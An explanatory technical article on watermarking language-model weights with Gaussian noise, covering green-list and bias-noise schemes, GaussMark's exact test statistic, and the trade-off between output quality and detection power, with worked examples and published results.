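# Watermarking Model Weights with Noise: The Trade-off Between Output Quality and Detection

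## What it means for a weight watermark to be invisible and detectable

A watermark in a language model is a hidden statistical pattern that the model's developer plants and can later test for with a secret key. Developers want watermarks to tell machine-written text from human writing, and sometimes to prove that someone else's model is a copy of theirs. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling program then draws the next token according to those probabilities. The scores depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

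A developer can put a watermark in the sampling program or in the weights. In the simplest kind of weight watermark, the developer adds a small random number to each of many weights and keeps the list of these numbers as the key. Adding the numbers to the base model produces the watermarked model.

### Why mark the weights

Most text watermarks act on the sampling step. This works when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because every reply passes through the developer's code. It fails for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that users of such a model have direct access to its next-token probabilities and can sample from them with ordinary code. A user can therefore remove the watermark by leaving out the watermarking step. The watermark persists only if it is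 in the probabilities themselves, which are computed from the weights. Gloaguen and colleagues add that good open models also make watermarks on closed models less effective, since anyone who wants unmarked text can switch to an open one.

Speed is a lesser reason to put the watermark in the weights. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) note in *MarkTune* that doing so adds no delay to generation, because the standard sampling code runs unchanged.

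Users retrain, compress and merge the models they download, which can damage a mark in the weights. The developer also has to keep the base model private, because anyone who has both versions can subtract one from the other and recover the key. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) states this condition for its own scheme, but it applies to any mark made by adding values to the weights. For the same reason, a developer cannot usefully mark a model that is already public.

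Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in machine-readable form. The first draft of a voluntary code supporting this duty suggested that open-weight models carry marks encoded in the weights during training, according to the law firm summary Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), is less specific. It requires signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and encourages model providers to watermark "at the model level", which it describes as adding the mark during inference, when the model generates output. The European Commission counted about 190 signatory organisations by the end of July 2026.

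### Reading the weights or reading the text

A detector may examine either the weights of a suspect model or a piece of text. Older work on neural networks mostly examined weights. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) describes the first such scheme, by Uchida and colleagues, in which the owner projects the weights onto a secret vector and compares the result with a threshold. The owner uses this test to check whether the suspect model is a copy of their own, and needs its weights to do so. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this white-box access, in contrast to black-box access, where the owner can only send queries and look at the replies.

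Text detection instead tests whether the developer's model wrote a given text, and it needs no access to the machine that produced the text. In *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025), the developer adds Gaussian noise to the weights but tests the text. The detector needs the key and the developer's own copy of the base model.

Noise in the weights could be detected either from the weights themselves or from the text the model generates. Someone with the weights can compare the key directly with millions of numbers, while someone with a page of text has only a few hundred token choices, each of which the noise influenced slightly or not at all. The trade-off between detection and output quality is therefore sharper for text, which is the subject of most recent research.

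### Two senses of "invisible"

People call a watermark invisible when it does not lower output quality, and also when an outsider without the key cannot tell that it is there. Gloaguen and colleagues list these as separate requirements, quality and undetectability. Ngo and colleagues make the same distinction for neural networks in general, calling them fidelity and security.

Whether a watermark harms output quality is separate from whether outsiders can notice it. Suppose a developer makes a model often use "large" instead of "big". Nobody would call the prose worse, but anyone who collects enough samples can spot the pattern. If a watermark instead makes the prose clumsy, an outsider who has never seen the base model may assume the model is an ordinary weak one and not suspect a watermark.

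Cryptographers define undetectability strictly. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) requires that no efficient adversary can tell watermarked outputs from ordinary samples, even if the adversary chooses each prompt after seeing the earlier replies. A watermark that met this standard would also preserve output quality, because an adversary could use any noticeable drop in quality to detect the watermark.

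Distortion-freeness is a weaker condition that falls between the two senses. It requires the next-token probabilities to match those of the base model *on average over the random choice of key*. Researchers often use it as a proxy for quality. It does not by itself hide the watermark, and *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) shows that outsiders can detect many existing watermarks. The averaging is a particular problem for published weights, because a released model carries one fixed key and its users always get that key's shift in the probabilities rather than the average.

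From here on, "invisible" means that the output is as good as it was without the watermark, which is the first sense. Weight watermarks so far provide little invisibility in the second sense. Gloaguen and colleagues found that existing ones either share the detectability problems of sampling-time watermarks or have no guarantee of secrecy.

### How a test for a watermark works

Suppose a developer tosses a coin for every word in the language and adds the word to a secret list if the coin lands heads. The watermarked model then favors listed words. If a text contains ten different words and nine of them are on the list, did the model write it?

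The *null hypothesis* is that the text has nothing to do with the list. If it is true, each word had an even chance of being listed, and the probability of nine or more hits out of ten is 11/1024, or about 1.1 percent. This probability is the *p-value*, the chance under the null hypothesis of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Eight hits would have given a p-value of 5.5 percent, which is much weaker evidence.

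A developer who decides to flag every ten-word text with nine or more hits accepts a *false positive rate* of 1.1 percent, the share of unwatermarked texts that the test wrongly flags. *Detection power* is the share of watermarked texts that the test correctly flags at that setting. Power depends on how strongly the model leans towards the list and on how much text there is:

| Length of text | Flag if listed words number | False positive rate | Power if the model picks listed words 70% of the time | Power if 90% of the time |
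|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 9 or more | 1.1% | 15% | 74% |
| 20 words | 16 or more | 0.6% | 24% | 96% |

A power figure means little without the false positive rate, which varies between papers. Bakshi and colleagues report power at a 1 percent false positive rate, while much of the GaussMark paper uses 5 percent. Even 1 percent is high in some settings. A school that ran such a test on 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves would expect to wrongly accuse about ten students.

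Block and colleagues insist on the null hypothesis that the text and the key are statistically independent, whoever or whatever wrote the text. Under the narrower null hypothesis that the base model wrote the text, the test could flag a person who used no model, because their style differs from the base model's. The 1.1 percent in the coin-toss example likewise comes from the randomness of the secret list, so it holds whatever the writer's style.

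### The green-list watermark

The best-known text watermark, from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), is a more refined version of this list, and experiments on weight watermarks regularly use it for comparison. The sampling program seeds a random number generator with the previous token to pick a fraction γ of the vocabulary as the "green list" for the next position, then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token before sampling. This makes green tokens more likely where many continuations are plausible, but changes almost nothing where only one makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The detector, which needs the list-making rule but not the model, rebuilds the list at each position, counts the green tokens, and computes z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)), where T is the number of tokens. This z measures the surplus of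 green tokens in standard deviations, and a threshold of z = 4 gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. In one 36-token example with γ = 0.25, the watermarked text had 28 green tokens, compared with an average of 9 expected without the watermark, for a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Detection depends heavily on δ. With γ = 0.5 and texts of about 200 tokens, the test at z = 4 caught 76.7 percent of watermarked texts at δ = 1 and 98.4 percent at δ = 2. The misses were mostly predictable text, such as templates and memorised passages, where few tokens were plausible at each position.

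### Distortion, perplexity and quality

"As good as before" needs a measurement, and the literature has several that do not agree with one another.

*Distortion* is how far the watermarked model's output distribution lies from the base model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a watermarked distribution p and a base distribution q,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ),

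where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. In words: take outputs from the watermarked model, ask how much more probable each one is under that model than under the base model, and average the logarithm of the ratio. The result is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the base model gives two tokens even odds and the watermarked model gives them 60 and 40 percent, the divergence is 0.02 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Divergences add up along a text, so 200 such choices come to about 4 nats.

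KL divergence does not measure how good the writing is. A model that switched from American to British spelling would diverge greatly from the original but write just as well. If a model doing sums became four times as likely to write a wrong digit, going from 1 percent to 4 percent, the divergence at that token would be about 0.026 nats, hardly more than in the harmless 60–40 case. Zhao and colleagues argue that KL divergence is far stricter than readers' sense of quality requires, because a small value limits the change in the probability of every possible event, including changes no reader would notice or mind. They also point out that the base model is itself imperfect, so a model can write well without staying close to it. Both points seem right, but they only justify allowing a larger divergence and don't show that any particular divergence is harmless.

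*Perplexity* measures how predictable a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Researchers use it in two ways, and the resulting figures are not comparable. Some have an outside model score the text that the watermarked model writes, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues did with a larger model from the same family. Others measure how well the watermarked model itself predicts human text, as Block and colleagues did in an appendix.

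Fluent text usually has low perplexity, but perplexity measures only how predictable text is, and dull or broken text can be very predictable. The lowest-perplexity sample that Kirchenbauer and colleagues print, at 1.04, is a near-copy of a news article that the model had memorised. Endless repetition is also predictable, so it scores well too. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues therefore count repeated three-token sequences alongside perplexity in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026).

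Benchmarks and preference comparisons come closer to measuring what users care about. A benchmark such as GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, tests whether the model still gets answers right. In a preference comparison, a judge picks the better of two responses, one from the base model and one from the watermarked model. Block and colleagues used a larger language model as a proxy for human judges. These measures are coarse, so a result of "no significant loss" does not rule out a small one. On a test of a thousand questions, for example, chance alone can move a score by a percentage point or more.

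### The trade-off

The noise that a detector looks for also alters what the model writes. With very little noise, the watermarked model writes almost exactly as the base model would, and a page of its text holds almost no trace of the key. Adding more makes the trace easier to find, but it also disturbs what the model learned in training, and eventually the model makes more mistakes or writes worse prose. Detection also gets easier with longer texts and harder with a stricter limit on false accusations. Each amount of noise gives one combination of quality and detection power, and together these combinations form a trade-off curve. A fair comparison between two watermarks holds quality equal and compares detection, or the reverse, because almost any scheme can look strong if quality is ignored. A developer can easily move along the curve by changing the amount of noise, but it is harder to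 find a better curve, which requires changes to the weights that show up clearly in the test without making the text worse for readers.

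## Noise read back from the weights, 2017 to 2024

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) introduced the first weight watermark in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*. They hid a string of bits in the weights of image classifiers during training.

The model's owner picks the watermark's bits and a secret matrix of random numbers, with one row for each bit. The owner also picks a layer and averages its weights over its filters, the small blocks of weights that the layer slides across an image. This gives a list of numbers that does not depend on the order of the filters. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each number in the list by the matching number in that bit's row and adds the products. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

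To write the bits, the owner adds a term to the loss that training minimises:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w)

Here E₀ is the ordinary loss and E_R is a penalty that grows as the sums move away from the intended bits. The constant λ, 0.01 in the experiments, sets how much the penalty counts. Many settings of a large network's weights work about equally well, and Uchida and colleagues argue that the penalty only has to steer training towards one that carries the mark.

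On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, the unmarked network misclassified 8.04 percent of test images. A network given a 256-bit mark with a fully random secret matrix, which spreads each bit over all the weights, misclassified 7.97 percent. The error rate was 8.21 percent with a sparser matrix that stored each bit in a single averaged weight, and 8.37 percent with one that stored it in the difference between two. With 10,000 test images, chance alone moves an error rate of 8 percent by about 0.3 points, so these gaps are weak evidence that the choice of matrix matters. The histograms of the weights are better evidence, because both sparse matrices visibly deformed them and the random matrix did not.

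Uchida and colleagues also tried to write the mark into an already trained network, changing the weights as little as possible and ignoring the classification task. A weak setting left 32 percent of the bits wrong, and the weakest setting they tried that got every bit right raised the test error to 10.57 percent. Adding noise after training may still work for a mark that only has to identify the owner's model, because it can spread a single bit over millions of weights. Uchida and colleagues were embedding 256 bits in 576 averaged weights, nearly one bit for every two.

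### How far the key stands out

Take the simplest case. The base model has n weights to be marked, centred on zero with a natural spread (standard deviation) of s. The owner draws a key ξ of n independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ and adds it to the weights. Later the owner multiplies the key entry by entry with the suspect model's weights and adds up the products. For a true copy the total splits into two sums:

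Σ ξᵢ(wᵢ + ξᵢ) = Σ ξᵢwᵢ + Σ ξᵢ²

The first sum is chance. Its terms are as often negative as positive, they mostly cancel, and what remains has a standard deviation of about σs√n. In the second sum every term is positive, so nothing cancels and the total comes to about nσ². Dividing the signal by the chance variation gives

nσ² / (σs√n) = σ√n / s.

This is how many standard deviations above chance the watermarked model scores, as long as σ is small compared with s. Suppose the noise is 1 percent of the natural spread and the owner marks one million weights. Then σ/s is 0.01, √n is 1,000, and the score is 10. The probability that an unrelated model would score that high is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴.

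That probability does not depend on how the weights are distributed. If the owner drew the key independently of the suspect model, the total divided by σ and by the length of the suspect's weight vector follows a standard normal distribution exactly.

Such faint noise suffices because the detection score grows with the number of marked weights, while the disturbance to each unit does not. A unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the noise adds its own weighted sum of the same inputs. If the weights were random with spread s, the added sum would typically be σ/s times as large as the original, so noise of 1 percent would disturb the unit by about 1 percent, however many weights the layer has. Trained weights are not random, so this is only a rough guide. The detection score is proportional to σ/s times √n, where n is the number of marked weights. With a hundred times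 as many marked weights, the owner can use a tenth of the noise and keep the same score. Storage precision limits how faint the noise can be, because many models keep their weights in 16-bit formats with only two or three significant digits, and noise far below that precision mostly rounds away.

An owner who has kept the base model can get a much higher score by subtracting its weights first. In an exact copy, only the key remains, and the score in the example rises from 10 to √n, or 1,000. If a user has retrained the copy, the remainder also contains the drift from retraining. The size of the drift then replaces s in the formula, provided that it is well above σ and the drift is unrelated to the key.

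### Gaussian noise on the output biases

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, October 2024) presents a scheme that watermarks a language model by adding noise to its last layer only, with one detector for the weights and another for text. That layer computes each token's logit as a weighted sum plus a constant, called the token's bias. The developer adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ to each bias. The n added numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, form the key. In every context, a key entry of 0.5 makes a token about 1.65 times as likely as before, relative to a token whose bias is unchanged.

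The weight detector subtracts the base model's biases from the suspect model's and takes the inner product of the difference with the key. For an exact copy, this is about nσ². The detector reports a watermark if the inner product exceeds a fixed fraction of that value and the suspect's biases lie within a set distance of the published ones.

The text detector needs only the key and the text. It adds up the key entries for each distinct token in the text and compares the total with a threshold that grows with the number of distinct tokens. It ignores repeats because a second "the" has the same key entry as the first and adds no new evidence.

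Suppose that a very large number of tokens are equally plausible at some position. The watermarked model draws those with high key entries more often, so the average entry of the token it draws is σ² instead of zero. After k distinct tokens the total is about kσ², whereas for unrelated text it would be zero, give or take σ√k. The watermark is therefore about σ√k standard deviations above chance, which is 3.9 for σ = 0.5 and 60 distinct tokens. Someone with an exact copy of the biases and the base model would get √n standard deviations, where n is the vocabulary size, or about 220 for a vocabulary of 50,000.

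Real text falls short even of 3.9, because many positions have only one or two sensible tokens. Christ and colleagues handle this by assuming that at a constant fraction of the distinct tokens, the model's probability was spread fairly evenly over the plausible choices. Under that assumption and a few approximations, they prove that the text detector succeeds almost certainly once the text is long enough. The proof guarantees little for texts of ordinary length. Their bound on the share of missed texts is exp(−σ⁴T) for T distinct tokens, so at σ = 0.3 it is still about 36% at 125 distinct tokens, and most responses in their experiments had fewer than 100.

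### Why removal should cost more than embedding

The best-known result of the paper is that an attacker must change the biases far more to remove the mark than the developer did to add it. The argument is short. Let u be the change that an attacker makes to the published biases. The weight detector's inner product becomes

‖ξ‖² + u·ξ,

where the first term is about nσ². To erase the mark, the attacker has to make the second term about as large and negative. An attacker who had the key could do this by subtracting it, a change of length only σ√n. Without any idea of the key's direction, the attacker gets a u·ξ that is random, with a standard deviation of σ‖u‖. To reach −nσ² the change then needs a length of about σn divided by a factor for luck. Allowing for luck of order √log n makes the required length about σn/√log n, against σ√n for embedding. The ratio is "nearly √n". For 50,000 tokens,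 √n is about 220 and the logarithmic factor brings the ratio down to 60 or so, leaving aside constants that the theorem does not specify.

These results depend on what the attacker knows. Christ and colleagues assume that after seeing the published biases, the attacker's beliefs about the original biases form a Gaussian centred on the published values, with the same standard deviation σ as the noise, so the attacker's best guess at the original biases is the published ones. They point out that some such limit is unavoidable, because an attacker who knew enough about good text could ignore the watermarked model and train a new one.

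For most current models, though, the attacker does have a better guess. Gloaguen and colleagues observe that no prominent open architecture has biases in its output layer. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites the standard Hugging Face code for LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral, which switches them off. A developer who wants this watermark therefore has to add a bias vector to the architecture. Since the original biases were effectively zero, the published vector is the key itself, and anyone can delete it to get the base model back with no loss of quality. The theorem doesn't apply to these models because its assumption fails.

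The theorem also uses a proxy for quality, measuring the damage an attacker does by the straight-line distance between the altered biases and the originals. A large distance does not necessarily mean worse writing. Adding the same large number to every bias moves the vector far from the original without changing any probability, because the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. The owner can undo this particular change by subtracting the average before testing. The corresponding theorem for text is further limited to attackers who alter only the biases.

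### What the experiments measured

Christ and colleagues tested two of Meta's older models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, on prompts for stories, essays and Python code, with responses of up to 300 tokens. On the smaller model, the text detector caught at least 80 percent of responses once σ reached 0.5. They plot detection at false positive rates of 1 and 5 percent but do not say which rate the 80 percent figure refers to. The plots leave out responses with fewer than 20 distinct tokens. Strong noise makes the models repeat themselves, so this omission makes the results for strong noise look better.

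A simpler detector, which only counts the tokens with positive key entries, did clearly worse. This makes sense because a token with an entry of 1.2 is better evidence than one with 0.1, but the detector counts them equally.

Another language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored the quality of each response out of 100. Unwatermarked text averaged 59.9, and Christ and colleagues report that the watermarked models kept a similar quality. Each average comes from 60 responses of three different kinds, so it might easily not show a moderate loss.

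They then attacked the marked OPT-6.7B by adding more Gaussian noise to the biases:

| Attacker's noise | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal to σ | Detection stays above 80% for σ of 0.6 or more |
| Twice σ | Quality reaches zero at σ = 1, with at least 50% of responses still detected |
| Five times σ | Quality is close to zero for σ of 0.6 or more |

These results agree with the theorem, but random noise is about the least informed attack possible. Deleting the bias vector works far better and takes less effort.

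Later groups retested the scheme on newer models, and it worked well as a text watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues added noise of σ = 0.6 to Meta's Llama-2-7B and, in a test of 100 texts of 200 tokens each, detected 98 percent at a 5 percent false positive rate. Median perplexity was 7.5. A model they had trained to imitate a green-list watermark reached 99 percent at a perplexity of 6.6. With stronger noise of σ = 0.8, Bakshi and colleagues detected over 99 percent of news continuations at a 1 percent false positive rate on both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. On Llama-2-7B, at a setting where the text had a perplexity of about 13.3, the detection rate was only about 87 percent. The watermark was harder to detect in Python code, because its syntax leaves fewer choices. At σ = 0.8 and a 0.1 percent false positive rate, the detector caught 72 percent of code samples from Llama and 60 percent from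 Mistral.

The noise in these tests is fairly strong. At σ = 0.8, the ratio of the probability of a token shifted up by one standard deviation to that of a token shifted down by one standard deviation is about five times what it was in the base model.

### The same tokens in every context

Bakshi and colleagues, whose own scheme uses designed weight changes instead of random noise, object that a fixed bias favours the same tokens in every context. This makes it equivalent to a single fixed green list, which outsiders can reconstruct from output alone.

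In principle, anyone with enough of the model's text can reconstruct the key by counting how often each token occurs and comparing the counts with those for unmarked text of the same kind. The logarithm of the ratio estimates the token's key entry. If unmarked text would contain a token 100 times, the estimate has an error of about 0.1, which is small compared with key entries of typical size 0.5 or 0.8. Reaching that count for a token that makes up one in a thousand takes about 100,000 tokens of output. The same method would mostly average the watermark away if the green list depended on the previous token, as in the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, because each token is green after some tokens and not after others.

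The attack is limited by its comparison text. A different model or a human corpus uses words at different frequencies, and the attacker cannot distinguish these differences from key entries. Estimates for rare tokens also stay uncertain until the attacker has counted a lot of text. The attacker therefore gets only an approximate copy of the key, but subtracting it still removes much of the correlation that the detector measures. The attack also contradicts the theorem's assumption, because an attacker with decent comparison text can estimate the original biases more accurately than by using the published ones. If the architecture originally had no output biases, anyone who downloads the model can read the key directly, without counting tokens.

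### Marks that change no output at all

Adding noise to the weights always disturbs the model's outputs at least a little. Some other changes to the weights leave the outputs unchanged, so they can hold a watermark without reducing output quality.

Each block of a language model contains a layer of several thousand intermediate units, whose order is arbitrary. If the developer reorders them and rearranges the connecting weights on both sides to match, every output stays the same apart from rounding, so the chosen order can serve as a watermark. Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025) build a scheme on this in *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes*. In Llama-3.2-1B they find up to 33 places to apply a reordering, two in each of 16 blocks and one in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. To read the mark, the owner compares the suspect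 model's weights with the original's and works out where each unit moved.

The KL divergence between the marked and unmarked models is zero, so both produce any given text with the same probability, and no detector can tell from the text which model produced it. A mark can be detected from text only if it changes the model's output distribution.

An attacker can also shuffle the units again at random without hurting the model. Luan and colleagues respond by spreading the model's identifier over the available places with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the identifier can be recovered if a limited number of places are scrambled. If the attacker scrambles all of them, the identifier is lost, though the owner can almost always tell that someone tampered with the model.

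Shuffling the units of a noise-marked layer also hides the mark, because the key no longer lines up with the weights and the correlation falls to chance. An owner who has the base model can use it to restore the original order before testing for the mark, which should be easy when the noise is only 1 percent of the weights. Noise on the output biases can't be hidden this way, because the vocabulary fixes their order.

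### Weight-read marks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on marks read from the weights is mostly about attackers who have access to the model itself. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) describes two weaknesses of the 2017 method. In a forging attack, a thief invents a message and computes a secret matrix that extracts it from the stolen model's unchanged weights. In an overwriting attack, the thief trains a second mark into the same weights. Uchida and colleagues had already seen signs of the overwriting problem. A second 256-bit mark flipped 30.9 percent of the first mark's bits in a layer with 576 averaged weights, but only 0.4 percent in a layer with 2,304.

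A noise mark is just as easy to forge, because a "key" built from the published weights will correlate with them. The σ√n/s calculation is therefore evidence of ownership only if the owner can show that the key existed before the weights were published, for example by depositing a sealed copy. Yao and colleagues address this by computing the message from the secret matrix with a one-way hash function. Any adjustment to the matrix changes the message unpredictably, so a thief cannot construct a matrix to fit the weights. The message also selects which weights carry the mark, so two parties' marks are mostly in different weights.

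Retraining remains the harder problem. The 2017 mark survived it with no wrong bits in the original tests, and it also survived the removal of 65 percent of the marked layer's weights. But *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites several later studies that erased most watermarks under certain training settings. Its own method puts the mark in particular frequency components of a layer's filters. The paper proves that retraining leaves these components unchanged if the layer's input is constant across the image, and nearly unchanged if the input varies slowly. The proof covers convolutional layers, which image networks use, and gives no guarantee for language models. *SAME* (November 2026) still lists retraining among the threats to such marks.

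## January 2025: GaussMark's Gaussian key and its exact test

GaussMark puts the noise deeper in the network than the output biases, so the noise's effect on each token depends on the text so far. Block and colleagues released the method in January 2025 and published it that July at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They built on the observation that small random changes to a language model's weights can preserve or even improve the quality of its output.

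Moving the noise to inner weights makes detection harder. An inner weight affects every token by an amount that varies with the context, so the detector can no longer add up one key entry per token. GaussMark's detector has to compute, for each text, which changes to the weights would have made that text more probable.

### The algorithm

The developer first chooses d weights to mark, usually one matrix in a feedforward layer. Each block of the model has one of these layers, made up of intermediate units, and the matrix sets how strongly each unit responds to the context. In Llama-2-7B, for example, Zhao and colleagues marked a matrix of about 45 million weights near the model's output.

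1. **Embedding.** The developer draws the key ξ, a list of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and adds it to the chosen weights. In symbols, ξ ~ N(0, σ²I). No training is involved.
2. **Generation.** Users run the watermarked model with ordinary sampling code.
3. **Detection.** The developer takes a text y and computes its log-likelihood gradient g under the base model. Each entry of g gives the rate at which the text's log-probability rises as one marked weight increases. The developer then computes the test statistic

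ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖).

Here ⟨ξ, g⟩ is the inner product, the sum of each key entry times the matching gradient entry. The length ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared gradient entries. The developer flags the text if ψ is above a threshold, which is 1.64 for a false positive rate of 5 percent and 2.33 for 1 percent.

The test works because watermarking moves the model's weights from their base values in the direction ξ. The watermarked model therefore tends to generate text that becomes more probable when the weights move in that direction, which makes the inner product positive.

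### From the likelihood ratio to ψ

Suppose that only two models could have written a text, the base model or the watermarked one. A basic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, gives the most powerful test for any chosen false positive rate: compare the text's probabilities under the two models and flag it if the ratio is high enough. With θ for the marked weights of the base model, the logarithm of that ratio expands as

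log p_{θ+ξ}(y) − log p_θ(y) = ⟨ξ, g⟩ + ½ ξᵀHξ + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. GaussMark keeps only the first term.

The second term can be as large as the first, but for a given text it usually varies little with the key. It consists mostly of squared noise entries, and a sum of many squares is nearly the same for every draw. Dropping it therefore shifts the score by an almost fixed amount, which adjusting the threshold can offset.

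A developer could use the full ratio instead, as Bakshi and colleagues do in OpenStamp. They acknowledge that its typical value on unwatermarked text depends on the text's source, so no single null distribution gives valid p-values for every source. With a random key, a developer could still get a valid p-value by ranking the real key's ratio among those of thousands of dummy keys, but each dummy key would need its own pass through a differently altered model. The linear term ⟨ξ, g⟩ is much easier to calibrate because its standard deviation over random keys is exactly σ‖g‖. Dividing by this puts every text on the same scale.

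For a single text, the division doesn't affect the test's power, because it rescales the score and the threshold together. It can reduce power across a collection of texts that differ in how much evidence they can carry. Suppose half the texts are memorised passages in which the noise leaves no trace, while in the other half the watermark raises ψ by 2 on average without changing its spread. At a threshold of 2.33, the test catches 37 percent of the watermarked texts in the other half and about 19 percent of all watermarked texts. A detector that never flagged memorised passages could lower its threshold to 2.05 for the rest and still have an overall false positive rate of 1 percent. It would then catch 48 percent of the watermarked texts that aren't memorised, or 24 percent of all watermarked texts.

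The extra power would raise the risk of a false accusation from 1 percent to 2 percent for anyone whose text fell in the informative half. GaussMark's test lacks that power because it keeps the false positive rate the same for every text.

### Why the false positive rate is exact

Take any text that is independent of the key. The gradient g depends only on the text and the base model, so knowing it reveals nothing about the key, and the proof can treat it as a fixed list of numbers. The inner product Σ ξᵢgᵢ is then a sum of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, which is itself Gaussian with mean zero. Variances of independent numbers add, so its variance is

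Σ σ²gᵢ² = σ²‖g‖².

Dividing by σ‖g‖ gives a standard normal distribution, which has mean zero and variance one. The p-value is therefore 1 − Φ(ψ), where Φ(ψ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below ψ.

This proof holds regardless of who wrote the text, so it covers a poem, a legal template or the output of another company's model. It requires no minimum length and no assumptions about how language models behave. Zhao and colleagues note only that the gradient must be finite and nonzero.

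The noise scale cancels out. If z is a list of standard Gaussian numbers and the key is ξ = σz, then ψ = ⟨z, g⟩/‖g‖, which doesn't contain σ at all. A developer who doubles the noise changes how well the model writes and how often the test catches its text, but an essay by someone who never used the model gets exactly the same score as before. **The noise scale affects output quality and detection power, never the rate of false accusations.**

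The same reasoning holds despite many practical complications, such as rounding of the published weights or retraining by users. These can weaken the watermark, but they cannot create a link between the key and an unrelated text. The reasoning fails if the developer computes the gradient from the watermarked weights, because those weights contain the key and the gradient would no longer be independent of it.

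### What "exact" leaves open

The guarantee averages over random draws of the key, but a developer draws one key and tests many texts with it. Texts with similar gradients get similar scores, so if the test wrongly flags a student's essay, it is more likely than usual to flag the same student's next essay on the same subject. Two flags on such essays are weaker evidence than two flags from independent tests.

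A whole class of texts could also score high or low together under a particular key. The gradients average to zero for text from the base model itself, but generally not for human text, because the model fits human writing imperfectly. If this nonzero average gave any two human texts' scores a correlation of 0.04 over random keys, the actual false positive rate at a nominal 1 percent would range from roughly 0.5 to 1.5 percent for typical keys. A developer can check for this before release by running the test on texts known to be human. In a related check of MarkTune, which uses the same statistic, Zhao and colleagues tested text generated with one key against other keys drawn independently. The detection rates stayed close to the nominal level.

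Testing a text against many keys also raises the chance of a false positive. With 50 independent keys and a 1 percent false positive rate for each, an unrelated text has about a 40 percent chance of matching at least one. The developer would need a stricter threshold to keep the overall rate at 1 percent.

Text can also depend on the key without coming from the watermarked model. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained an unwatermarked model to imitate a watermarked one's probabilities, and the test detected most of the imitator's text. That text depends on the key through the imitator's training, so the exact guarantee doesn't cover it. A positive result is evidence of some connection with the key, which could be indirect.

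### An example with three weights

A toy model has three tokens, A, B and C, and one weight for each, which is the token's logit. All three weights are zero, so the base model picks each token a third of the time, whatever came before. The developer draws a key with σ = 0.5 and adds it to the weights. The watermarked model then generates 12 tokens.

| Token | Key entry | Base probability | Watermarked probability | Count in the text | Gradient |
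|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 33% | 55% | 7 | 3 |
| B | −0.1 | 33% | 27% | 3 | −1 |
| C | −0.5 | 33% | 18% | 2 | −2 |

In this model each gradient entry is the token's count minus the count that the base model would average, which is 4. The inner product is 0.6 × 3 + (−0.1) × (−1) + (−0.5) × (−2) = 2.9. The gradient's length is √(9 + 1 + 4) = 3.74. So

ψ = 2.9 / (0.5 × 3.74) = 1.55,

and the p-value is about 6 percent. A person who happened to use the tokens 3, 4 and 5 times would get a gradient of (−1, 0, 1) and a score of −1.56, far from any threshold for flagging.

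Halving the noise to σ = 0.25 makes every key entry half as large. For the same 12 tokens, the numerator and denominator both halve, so ψ is still 1.55. But the watermarked model now picks A only 44 percent of the time, so it produces text that leans this strongly towards A less often.

With the original key, the exact log-likelihood ratio of the 12-token text is 1.64 instead of 2.9. The difference of 1.26 comes from the terms that GaussMark drops. In this small model, with a given key, those terms have the same value for every 12-token text, so they don't affect which text scores higher.

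Three weights are far too few for a useful watermark. ψ can't exceed ‖ξ‖/σ, which is 1.57 here, however long the text is, because the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. For a random key this limit is typically about √d, or roughly 6,700 for a matrix of 45 million weights, and real texts score far below it.

### What the detector needs

The detector needs the text, the key and the base model's weights. It runs one forward pass to compute the text's probability and one backward pass to get the gradient. If the marked layer is close to the output, the backward pass can stop after a few layers. The developer can store a short secret seed instead of millions of key entries, because a random number generator can rebuild the entries from the seed.

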